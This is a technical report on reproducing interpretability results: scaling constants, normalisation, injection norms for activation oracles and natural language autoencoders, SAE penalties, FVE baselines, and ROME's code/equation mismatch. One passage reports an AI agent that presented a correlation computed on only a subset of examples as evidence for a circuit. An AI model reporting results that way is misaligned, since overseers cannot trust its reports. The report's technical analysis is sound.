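# Reproducing interpretability results from released code: scaling constants, normalisation and the choice of activations

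## What has to match for an interpretability result to be reproduced

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. In most of this work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, a researcher starts by running the model on a text and recording some of the numbers it computes. The researcher then analyses or changes those numbers, for example to find where the model stores a fact, to shift its behaviour, or to turn its internal state into readable English.

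A paper mostly explains the central idea of its method. The method also requires smaller decisions that the idea leaves open, such as which layer and which word of the text to record from, and what to multiply the recorded values by before reusing them. These decisions are conventions, and anyone who repeats the work has to match them, whether the paper discusses them at length, mentions them once in an appendix, or they appear only in the code.

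### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. All embeddings have the same number of entries, which is the model's width. They then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process using a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer changes only by addition. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads that bring in information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP, that processes each position separately. If h is the stream before a layer, a is the attention output and m is the MLP output, the stream after the layer is h + a + m. After the last layer,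 a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the norm of the residual stream grows as blocks add terms to it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes the model's need for normalisation to this growth with depth. Current models normalise the input to each block but leave the stream itself at its raw size. LayerNorm, the older procedure, takes a vector z, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry, giving ((z − μ)/σ) ⊙ γ + β. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries; *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes it as the usual choice now. Both procedures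 discard the overall size of their input, so the next normalisation removes some errors of scale, but not all.

The root mean square of n numbers differs from their ordinary norm only by a factor of √n, but such constants can matter. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, reports that using the ordinary norm instead did not work for layer normalisation.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one token, but the term is also used more loosely. Ferrando and colleagues treat "activations" and "representations" as synonyms, and reserve "neuron activations" for the values inside the MLP after its non-linear function. "The activation at layer 20" could therefore mean the residual stream before the layer, after it, or between its attention and MLP blocks, or it could mean something inside a block. The three residual stream vectors have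 the same width, so a program that expects one will accept either of the others.

### Four steps from a text to a score

Most methods go through four steps. The researcher extracts an activation, transforms it, uses it, and scores the result.

Extracting an activation requires a layer, a point within that layer, a token position and the exact text, including any surrounding formatting. The transformation may scale the vector to a given norm, subtract a mean, average over many texts or take the difference between two activations. Each of these operations requires its own constant or reference data. Scoring requires a measure, a set of test examples and a baseline.

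The methods differ most in the third step. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. Weight editing uses activations to compute a change to the model's parameters, usually so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations injected into it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the more the text has preserved. Circuit analysis looks for the set of components, often attention heads, that produces a particular behaviour.

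Oracles and NLAs show how far conventions can diverge under nearly the same idea. Both give an activation to a language model and ask for words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a question mark in the prompt as a placeholder for each activation. After the model's second layer they add the activation v to the stream h at that position, rescaled to the norm of what is already there:

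h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

They add rather than replace because replacement, which earlier work had used, made the norm of the activations grow excessively during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use replacement. Their verbalizer receives the activation in place of a special token's embedding, before the first layer, at a norm that does not depend on the surrounding stream. They call the multiplier a "fixed constant factor" in the main text and leave the choice of its value to the appendix. A reader who knew only the shared idea could implement either method, or a third.

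### One sentence through the four steps

A model should complete the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this sentence as an example for ROME, a weight-editing method. Suppose the edit should make the model answer "Paris" instead.

The editing method first extracts a vector that represents the subject, taken from inside the MLP of one middle layer at the last token of "Space Needle". Because earlier words affect this vector, the method puts random openings before the subject and averages the results to get the key. To limit the edit's effect on other facts, it also uses Wikipedia to estimate what such vectors look like in ordinary text. Next it searches for a second vector, the value, that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty during this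 search keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. The method then changes one weight matrix so that the key produces the value. The last step is to test the edited model on the statement, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact.

A team that wanted to repeat this from the text alone would need at least the following.

| Step | Choice | Account by Meng and colleagues |
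|---|---|---|
| Extract | Layer | One layer in the middle range |
| Extract | Point in the block | Inside the MLP, after the non-linear function |
| Extract | Token | Last token of the subject |
| Extract | Text before the subject | 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, generated by the model |
| Transform | Combination | Mean over the openings |
| Transform | Reference data | Covariance of such vectors, without subtraction of the mean, over a sample of Wikipedia |
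| Use | Target value | Result of an optimisation with a penalty on drift |
| Use | Change to the weights | Rank-one update (the simplest kind of matrix change) to the MLP's second matrix |
| Score | Success | The intended answer is the model's top prediction |
| Score | Test prompts | Statement, paraphrase, unrelated fact |

The list is still missing items such as the size of the Wikipedia sample and the optimisation settings. Meng and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full implementation details.

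The choice of layer and token comes from an earlier experiment that has its own conventions. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the state at layer 15, at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 points. The scaling constant for the noise, three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, appears in a footnote. They report that their results are robust under other noise settings, but few papers can run such a check on every entry in a list like the one above.

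### Reproduction and rebuild

The number of these choices that a second team has to make for itself depends on what it starts with. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and finds the same few words used for eight different concerns. It builds on three terms from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *Repeatability* means that the original authors get their result again with their own code and data. *Reproducibility* means that a different team gets it with the original code and data. *Replicability* means that a different team gets a congruent result with different code, different data or both. The ACM revised the second and third terms to agree better with the usage of the US National Academies, as *Stability is Stable* (2023) recounts.

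In this report, a reproduction means obtaining a reported result again with the authors' own code or weights. A rebuild means a new implementation or training run of a published method by other people.

A reproduction carries over every convention in the code, including undocumented ones, so its success shows that the code yields the reported numbers but not that the text describes the code accurately. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability projects. In one case, an AI agent had carried out the project and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit. The evaluator got 0.72 in all three of its runs, because the agent had computed the correlation on only a subset of the examples. The higher figure favours the original claim, but nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading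 the report.

A rebuild tests a paper's written description of its method. If it succeeds, either the authors stated every convention that matters or the rebuilders guessed the missing ones well enough. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because a missed convention and a finding that does not hold can look the same.

Reproducing a result also requires a criterion for what counts as the same result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a claim about a circuit is often a list of specific attention heads, such as head 1 in layer 3. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect two models with the same architecture and training data to put the same function in the same numbered head if they started from different random values. Trott compared nine such random starts for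 each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at about the same stage of training in all the models, around 1,000 steps in, but their positions varied considerably more. Failing to find the function in head 1 of layer 3 would therefore be a serious discrepancy if the rebuild used the original weights, but does not by itself refute the claim if the model was retrained.

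### Silent failure

A wrong guess about a convention often causes a silent failure, in which the program finishes without an error and gives plausible output. A crash would do less harm because it would show that something was wrong. Silent failures belong to a wider class that programmers call silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts these with crashes, endless loops and memory errors, which tools can detect. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) says the basic reason machine learning has so many silent bugs is that nobody knows the correct output in advance. Gwardys's checks found a model in timm, a library of image classifiers, whose prediction for one picture depended on the other pictures processed with it.

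One difficulty specific to interpretability is that matrix arithmetic accepts any vector of the right width, even if its values are wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) lists five bugs from a project on why AI agents ask needless questions, and two of them produced wrong activations that raised no error. In one, the loading code never filled in an attention weight in the project's version of the model OLMo-3. Different prompts then gave bit-identical activations at the last position, and every later analysis would have run on them without an error. In the other, the software preprocessed the model's weights in a way that changed the values in the residual stream. The researchers passed these values to an SAE from Gemma Scope, a published collection trained on values from unprocessed models, and the SAE still returned a decomposition with a normal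 number of active directions.

In one case, a reconstruction error of 8.65 led researchers to look more closely at their SAE. They found a bug by reading the code, but fixing it only lowered the error to 8.58. Their measure divided by the variance between episodes, which was tiny because the episodes came in nearly identical pairs, so the measure was useless with or without the bug. They never measured how the bug had affected the later analysis.

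With methods that produce text, a language model can also write fluently about an activation and be wrong even when every convention is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations make verifiably false claims about the input, such as naming a particular king when the text only refers to the dynasty. An oracle they trained, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up a rationale about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the standing problems of oracles, and adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Some mistakes are obvious from the output, as when a verbalizer without its preliminary training stage wrote nonsense. Unless the output is that bad, a reader can't infer much about whether the injection scale is right from a vague or false answer,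 and even less from a fluent one.

Many of the scores used to check a reproduction have no obvious zero, so they need a reference value to be interpreted. Reconstruction is usually scored by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always predicting the mean activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.3 to 0.4 after the preliminary stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 for finished NLAs, so a rebuild that ends at 0.4 might have a wrong constant or might just need more training. In the ROME experiments, GPT-2 XL gets only 24.2% of unrelated facts right before any edit, so a score near 24% after an edit is a sign that the edit did no damage. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that had a secret word to hide. The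 oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A rebuild at 10% would beat that earlier method but reach only about half of the published result.

A perfect score can also mislead. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes an audit of whether tokens later in a text affect a model's activations at earlier positions, which they should not. Three models of the Falcon-H1 family showed a difference of exactly 0.0 at every layer. The audit was then tested on 24 deliberately planted faults and detected none of them, because the models, as loaded, did not respond to their input at all.

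## Which rescalings cancel out and which change the result

Some wrong constants are harmless because a later step divides them out, while others change what a network learns or computes. You can often tell which kind you have before running an experiment, by multiplying the quantity by a factor c and following c through the algebra until it either cancels or reaches something of fixed size.

### Four versions of one reconstruction loss

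Training an NLA reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the vector that the reconstructor produces from the text. Let u and w be these two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Then

‖u − w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖w‖² − 2u·w = 2(1 − cos)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define their loss this way, scaling activations to unit norm and summing the squared differences over all coordinates. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead scale both vectors to norm √d, where d is the width of the model, and average over the d coordinates. The larger norm multiplies the squared distance by d and the averaging divides it by d, so the result is again 2(1 − cos). *Train the Model, Not the Reader*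 (2026) uses the cosine itself as the objective, and maximising it minimises this loss.

The value changes if someone takes the norm from one version and the averaging from the other. For a cosine of 0.8 and a width of 3,584, which is the width of Qwen2.5-7B, the four combinations give:

| Norm of both vectors | Over the coordinates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 0.4 |
| √3,584 ≈ 59.9 | Mean | 0.4 |
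| 1 | Mean | 0.00011 |
| √3,584 ≈ 59.9 | Sum | 1,434 |

The same reconstructor minimises all four losses because they differ only by a constant factor. So a reimplementation that logs a loss of 0.0001 may be no better than one that logs 0.4.

No single constant relates the loss on normalised vectors to the loss on raw ones. Suppose a reconstruction points in the right direction but has half the right length. Its normalised error is 0, but its raw error is a quarter of the activation's squared norm, which is 4,225 for an activation of norm 130 and 422,500 for one of norm 1,300. A few very long activations can therefore dominate a raw loss.

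Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such outliers in Gemma-3-27B and compressed them by taking the logarithm of the error in the verbalizer's reward. They now normalise every vector first, so the error can't exceed 4. They note that the logarithm no longer serves its original purpose, but it still affects the result. In informal experiments, removing it slowed convergence but made the explanations substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

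### Training steps that remove a constant factor

The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn in different ways, so a factor in the loss reaches them by different routes.

The verbalizer in the open models learns through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each activation, the program samples a group of explanations, gives each a reward, and subtracts the group's mean reward. Most versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two explanations with errors of 0.4 and 0.5, and the reward is minus the logarithm of the error, the rewards are 0.916 and 0.693, which lie 0.112 above and below their mean. If the code divides every error by 3,584, the rewards become 9.100 and 8.877, still 0.112 above and below their mean. The logarithm turns the factor into an added constant, and subtracting the mean removes it.

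Without the logarithm, centring alone does not cancel a division by 3,584. The rewards −0.4 and −0.5 lie 0.05 from their mean, and the division shrinks that distance to 0.000014. Dividing the centred rewards by their standard deviation gives +1 and −1 whether or not the rewards were first divided by 3,584. But programs usually add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.0001, the rewards that were divided by 3,584 come out at ±0.12 instead of ±1, and the verbalizer gets about an eighth of the intended training signal.

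The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, usually with the optimiser Adam. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying the loss by a factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so the step stays the same size. Without Adam, dividing the loss by 3,584 would shrink the step by the same factor. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, typically 10⁻⁸, so the rescaling cancels out only while gradients stay well above that constant. For example, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ gives 99% of the full step, but dividing the loss by 3,584 reduces the gradient to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the step to less than 3% of its full size.

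### Clipping and second terms keep the factor

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit, so rescaling the loss can change which gradients are clipped. With a limit of 1, a gradient of norm 10 is shortened to 1 and a gradient of norm 0.5 is unchanged, so the first batch counts twice as much as the second. If we divide the loss by 3,584, neither gradient reaches the limit, and the first batch counts twenty times as much. Adam can't correct for this difference, because clipping multiplies the two gradients by different factors.

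In practice, rescaling matters more when the loss or reward has a second term, because it changes the balance between the two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training NLAs on the differences between a model and versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever the explanation contained the right word, and tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. On their scale, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the reward by 0.1, so a bonus of 1 is worth ten such improvements. If a team copied the weight of 1 but averaged over coordinates at unit norm, the bonus would be worth about 36,000 of them. The team would need a weight of 1/3,584, or 0.00028, to restore the intended balance.

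GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct the wrong weight because it acts on the sum of the two terms. The exception is a group in which every explanation contains the word, or none does. The bonus is then the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean removes it and the constant cancels as before. The wrong weight therefore affects only mixed groups, which are also the only groups where the bonus can affect training.

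In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims by having a language model score each explanation for accuracy from 1 to 9. They added β(s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, where s is the score. The 5 has no effect because subtracting the group mean removes it, and the 4 only rescales β. The right value of β, which they set to 0.0213, depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. If a rebuild on the same model, Qwen3-8B, divided that error by the width of 4,096, β would have to be about 0.000005 to keep the same balance between the two terms.

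They also give the rule behind this value of β, which is that the accuracy term should account for roughly half of the reward's variance. This rule works at any scale, so someone reimplementing the method can use it to find a suitable β without knowing how the original code averaged its errors.

The same question applies to the penalty that keeps a verbalizer's text close to that of its starting checkpoint. Bazzani and Mossing give this penalty a coefficient of 0.01. If a program subtracts the penalty from the reward before the group normalisation, the scale of the reconstruction error changes the balance between reward and penalty. If it adds the penalty to the loss afterwards, the normalisation has already cancelled that scale. Two programs with the same coefficient can therefore constrain the text to quite different degrees.

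### The sparsity penalty of an SAE

An SAE gives each learned direction a strength. The classic loss has a second term, an L1 penalty equal to λ times the sum of these strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The model's width and the norm of its activations both affect how strict a given λ is. This problem came to light when two teams compared errors on the same SAEs.

Suppose all activations become c times longer, as might happen when a researcher moves to a deeper layer. If the learned directions have fixed length, the SAE can represent the new data just as well by multiplying every strength by c. Let E be the old squared error, V the old variance of the activations and S the old sum of strengths. The effective penalty is the λ that would have given the same balance between the error and sparsity terms on the old data.

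| Error term in the loss | Loss after scaling | Effective penalty | Effective penalty if the code averages over 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | c²E + cλS | λ/c | 768λ/c |
| Squared error divided by variance | E/V + cλS | cλ | cλ if it averages the variance too, otherwise 768cλ |
| Square root of the squared error | c√E + cλS | λ | 27.7λ |

If the activations are ten times longer, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the error term under plain squared error, and ten times stronger if the squared error is divided by the variance. Only the square-root form keeps the balance between the two terms, because both grow by the same factor.

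Suppose a direction is present in an activation at strength 10, λ is 2, and the SAE assigns the direction strength f. Under plain squared error the loss is (10 − f)² + 2f, which is smallest at f = 9, so the penalty removes 10% of the true strength. After the activations are scaled by ten, the best value is 99 out of 100, so the penalty removes only 1%. If the squared error is instead divided by the variance, and the variance before scaling is 1 (roughly what a direction gives if it is active at strength 10 on 1% of tokens), the best value is again 9. After scaling, the variance is 100 and the loss is (100 − f)²/100 + 2f, which is smallest at f = 0, so the SAE drops the direction altogether even though only the scale of the data has changed.

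Averaging the squared error over the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small has a similar effect. With plain squared error, the loss becomes (10 − f)²/768 + 2f, and the best f is again 0. Restoring the best f to 9 would require lowering λ from 2 to 0.0026. In the square-root form, the averaging happens inside the root, so the factor is only √768, or 27.7. In all of these cases, the SAE trains normally but ends up with more or fewer active directions than the researcher expected.

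*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports much higher losses in deeper layers, attributes them to the larger norms there, and proposes a modified SAE architecture to correct for this. A simpler remedy, used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is to subtract the mean of each activation's entries and scale the result to unit norm before training, which removes c before the loss is computed. This also discards any information carried by the length, and it leaves the averaging question unresolved.

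### Two baselines for one fraction of variance explained

FVE depends on the ratio of the reconstruction error to the baseline error, so a constant cancels if it multiplies both. If the code averages the reconstruction error over 3,584 coordinates but sums the baseline error, a mediocre reconstruction scores 0.9998. That mistake is easy to spot. It is harder to notice that "always predicting the mean" can be read in two ways when the activations have unit norm.

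Unit vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their mean is shorter than 1. Call its norm m. The average squared distance from the unit vectors to their mean is 1 − m². If someone first stretches the mean back to unit norm, the average squared distance becomes 2(1 − m). For m = 0.61 these baselines are 0.63 and 0.78. A reconstruction error of 0.5 then gives

1 − 0.5/0.63 ≈ 0.20 with the plain mean
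1 − 0.5/0.78 ≈ 0.36 with the rescaled mean.

The rescaled mean always gives the higher score because its baseline is larger by (1 − m)². The model, text and reconstructed vectors are the same in both cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Blasi Núñez and colleagues both use the plain mean in their printed definitions. So does *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AR*, the description of a reconstructor on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which also gives enough figures to calculate the FVE with the rescaled baseline. The reported FVE is 0.343 and the mean cosine is 0.765. The error is therefore 2(1 − 0.765) = 0.47, and the plain-mean baseline is 0.47/(1 − 0.343) = 0.72. This gives m = 0.53 and a rescaled baseline of 0.93, with which the same reconstructor would have an FVE of 0.50.

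Both choices are defensible. The plain mean gives the actual variance of the unit vectors, which matches the name of the measure. But if the code scales every prediction to unit norm before scoring it, no constant prediction can reach that baseline. In the example with m = 0.61, predicting the mean every time would give an error of 0.78 and a score of −0.24. Against the rescaled mean, the same prediction would score exactly 0, as most readers would expect.

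The Affect AR page reports a score of −0.78 after shuffling the explanations among the activations. This is about what one should expect and doesn't suggest a bug. Two independent unit vectors from the same collection have an average squared distance of 2(1 − m²), exactly twice the plain baseline, so replacing each activation with another chosen at random gives a score of −1.

*Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* (AlexWortega) reports a best FVE of 0.353 before reinforcement learning for a small rebuild, with a baseline of 0.78, which implies an error of 0.50. The baseline could come from a plain mean of norm 0.47 or from a rescaled mean whose norm was 0.61 before rescaling. In the second case, the FVE against the plain-mean baseline would be only 0.20.

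The choice of baseline can't explain every disagreement, though. AlexWortega quotes an FVE of about 0.375 for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, whereas kitft's page for the released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 on the training data. Changing the baseline multiplies the unexplained part, 1 − FVE, by a factor between one half and two, but the unexplained parts here, 0.625 and 0.248, differ by a factor of 2.5. At least some of the gap must have another cause, such as different test data.

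The choice of activations used to compute the mean also matters when comparing several models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compute the baseline once, from the original model on neutral prompts, and use it for every fine-tuned version. If they had computed a separate baseline for each version, a change in the spread of its activations would have looked like a change in reconstruction quality.

### Injection scale and what the early layers do to a vector

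AlexWortega's settings file sets two constants to √2,048, or 45.25. One is the norm for vectors in the loss, and the other is the injection scale α, the norm of the activation when it enters the verbalizer. Changing the first to 1 divides the loss by 2,048, which mostly cancels, but changing α to 1 gives the verbalizer a different input.

At first sight α should cancel too. Each block normalises its input, so the first block computes nearly the same output o whether the vector arrives at norm 1 or norm 150. But the block then adds o to the stream at its raw size. With an injected vector of direction v̂, the stream becomes

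αv̂ + o

and the next block sees the direction of this sum. The relative size of the change is ‖o‖/α. If o is at right angles to v̂, the cosine between the stream and the original direction falls from 1 to α/√(α² + ‖o‖²).

Suppose that the first few blocks together add a vector of norm 10. At α = 1 the cosine drops to 0.10, and almost nothing of the activation's direction is left in the stream at that position. At α = 10 it is 0.71, and at α = 150 it is 0.998. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tuned α by a sweep and found that a value far above the norm of a normal token embedding works. They similarly suggest that a large α carries the vector nearly intact through the early layers to a depth where the weights can use it, though they say they haven't studied the mechanism carefully. The algebra supports the claim that the vector survives the early layers, but whether later layers can use it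 has to be tested by experiment.

### Setting a norm, multiplying, and matching what is there

Several rebuilds use the number 150. *nla qwen2.5 7b universal av*, a verbalizer page on Hugging Face, instructs users to set the vector's norm to 150 and never to multiply by 150, under a heading that calls this "the part everyone gets wrong". The two operations are

150 · v/‖v‖ and 150 · v

and the second result is ‖v‖ times as long as the first. They agree only if v already has norm 1. A companion page, *nla phi4 universal av v2*, puts the error at about 130 times too large for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which means that the raw activations there have a norm of about 130. Multiplication would inject a vector of norm 19,500.

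This is how a correct paper can lead to a wrong rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they multiply by a constant factor, and elsewhere that all activations have unit norm throughout. When activations have unit norm, multiplying by α is the same as setting the norm to α. A reader who misses the unit-norm statement and passes in raw activations gets the oversized vector. The wording on *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AV*, "with scale 150", could mean either operation, so users have to check the code. The sample code for *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18* avoids the problem by normalising and multiplying in the same line.

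An oversized vector has the opposite problem from a small one, because the blocks barely change its direction. If each block adds a vector of norm 10 or even 100, that has little effect on a stream of norm 19,500. The verbalizer's later layers at that position then receive the injected direction without the processing that earlier layers normally contribute. Multiplication also preserves the ratio between norms, so activations of norm 100 and 200 would enter at 15,000 and 30,000.

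The additive formula of Karvonen and colleagues, h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, has no constant to choose because it scales v to the norm of h. If v and h are at right angles, the sum has norm √2 · ‖h‖, about 1.41 times the original, and its cosine with v is 0.71. The model receives equal parts of the injected vector and the original activation. *qwen3 8b ao v3 best steering2p0 seed7* describes an oracle that rescales this sum to twice the original norm. This rescaling leaves the mixture unchanged and only makes it harder for later blocks to alter.

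The table below compares these options for ‖h‖ = 10 and ‖v‖ = 130, assuming the blocks add another vector of norm 10 at right angles to all the others.

| Injection | Norm on entry | Cosine with v on entry | Cosine with v after the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, norm set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Replace, norm set to 150 | 150 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Replace, multiplied by 150 | 19,500 | 1 | 1.000 |
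| Add, matched to ‖h‖ | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Add, then rescale to 2‖h‖ | 20 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

A lower cosine doesn't make the additive formula worse, because h is the same every time when the prompt is fixed, and a model can learn during training to ignore it. The risk is training with one formula and running with another. ceselder's *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b* is a verbalizer trained with the additive formula, although NLAs normally use replacement, and ceselder warns users to run it with the additive formula too.

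"Norm-matched" also leaves open whether to match the norm at each position or the mean across positions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method that explains SAE directions in words, injects a direction at several token positions and scales it to their mean norm. If two positions have norms of 20 and 60, the injected direction has norm 40, which is twice the stream's norm at the first position and two thirds of it at the second. If the direction is at right angles to the stream, its cosine with the resulting sum is 0.89 at the first position and 0.55 at the second. Matching each position separately would give 0.71 at both.

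Steering strength is ambiguous in the same way, because it multiplies a reference norm that differs between methods. To change the rhyme in a poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale a direction relative to the norm of the activation they are changing. Bazzani and Mossing use the median norm at the layer. When steering at every layer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let a strength of 1 correspond to the average norm at the middle layer. If the average norms at an early, middle and late layer were 20, 60 and 180, a strength of 0.1 on that last scale would add a vector of norm 6 at each layer, which is 30%, 10% and about 3% of those norms.

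### Normalising before or after combining

Whether a vector's length affects the result can also depend on when the code normalises the vector. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on averages over up to 256 neighbouring activations, and they set each activation to unit norm before averaging. Suppose two activations are at right angles, one with norm 30 and the other with norm 300. Averaging them first gives a vector whose cosine with the longer one is 0.995, so the shorter one barely affects its direction. Normalising them first gives an average whose cosine with each is 0.71.

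Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtract a model's activation from that of its fine-tuned version, and their method rescales every vector to norm √d. For Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of norm 2 and a difference of norm 50 would both be rescaled to norm 59.9. The verbalizer can describe the direction of the change but has no information about its size, and a difference that is mostly noise has the same norm as a real one. To measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations, they need a separate metric that compares the two activations directly and divides by the FVE baseline.

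A normalisation step inside a method can cancel a rescaling meant to test whether scale matters. *Exploring Generalization in NLA's* applies a verbalizer to layers other than the one it was trained on and finds that quality decays. Rescaling the activations to a common norm beforehand barely changed the quality curves, and the author concludes that the cause is geometric rather than a matter of scale. That conclusion follows if the injection step passes on the norm of its input. If the step sets the norm itself, the rescaling cancels out and the curves must match regardless of what caused the decay.

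## ROME: a model-editing method whose code differed from its equation

The code that Meng and colleagues released for ROME, the weight-editing method from the Space Needle example, used a different vector in part of the update formula from the one in their paper. For most facts the two vectors are similar enough that the edit comes out almost as intended, but for a few the change to the weights is hundreds of times too large, and a single edit ruins the model. Two groups traced these failures to the code in 2024, two years after the paper appeared.

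### The update formula and its key

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. A key vector k goes in and a value, Wk, comes out. Let the columns of K be the keys that the matrix already stores and the columns of V their values, so that WK is close to V. An edit should add one new pair, a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new answer, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues therefore look for the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ under the condition Ŵk* = v*. The solution is

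Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The factor v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines which inputs the change affects. C is KKᵀ, the covariance estimated from Wikipedia, and its inverse reduces the change along common directions. The denominator is a scalar that makes the edit exact. If you multiply Ŵ by k*, the denominator cancels and leaves Wk* + v* − Wk* = v*.

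In the paper, k* is the average over random openings from the Space Needle example. With N openings x₁ to x_N and the subject s, it is

k̄ = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

The paper's equation has this averaged key k̄ in every position. The code also computes a second key, k₀, from the prompt with no random opening, which can be called the bare key. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, show that the code adds the following to W:

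Δ = (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)

They had first looked to the method's objective to explain why some updates were so large, and examined the code only when they found no explanation there. The first version of *Rebuilding ROME* dates from March 2024. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, independently found the same mismatch.

### Why two keys can make the update very large

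With one key throughout, the denominator is k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, the squared length of the key in a rescaled coordinate system, so it is positive for every key. With two different keys, it becomes k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀, their dot product in that system, which is zero when they are at right angles there and can also be negative. The numerator does not have to shrink as the denominator approaches zero.

In a two-dimensional example with no rescaling (C is the identity matrix), the averaged key is (3, 0) and the gap between the new and old values has norm 10.

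| Bare key | Denominator | Norm of the update |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), same as the averaged key | 9 | 3.3 |
| (2.9, 0.5) | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| (0.01, 3) | 0.03 | 1,000 |

The edit works on the bare prompt in all three rows, because multiplying the code's new matrix by k₀ cancels the denominator, however small it is, and gives exactly v*. But it distorts the outputs for other inputs. In the last row, it adds 300 times the gap to the output for an input equal to the averaged key, which is roughly what the subject produces in the middle of a text. It also adds three times the gap to the output for an unrelated input such as (0.03, 2), which barely overlaps with the averaged key. A consistent edit would add 1% of the gap to that output.

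### Edits that disable a model

Researchers noticed the symptom before they knew the cause. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model edited one fact after another with ROME, or with its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, first forgets earlier edits gradually, then abruptly loses them and its other abilities. With ROME, a single edit could cause the abrupt loss, and Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. Afterwards, the model typically repeats a single word and can no longer take new edits.

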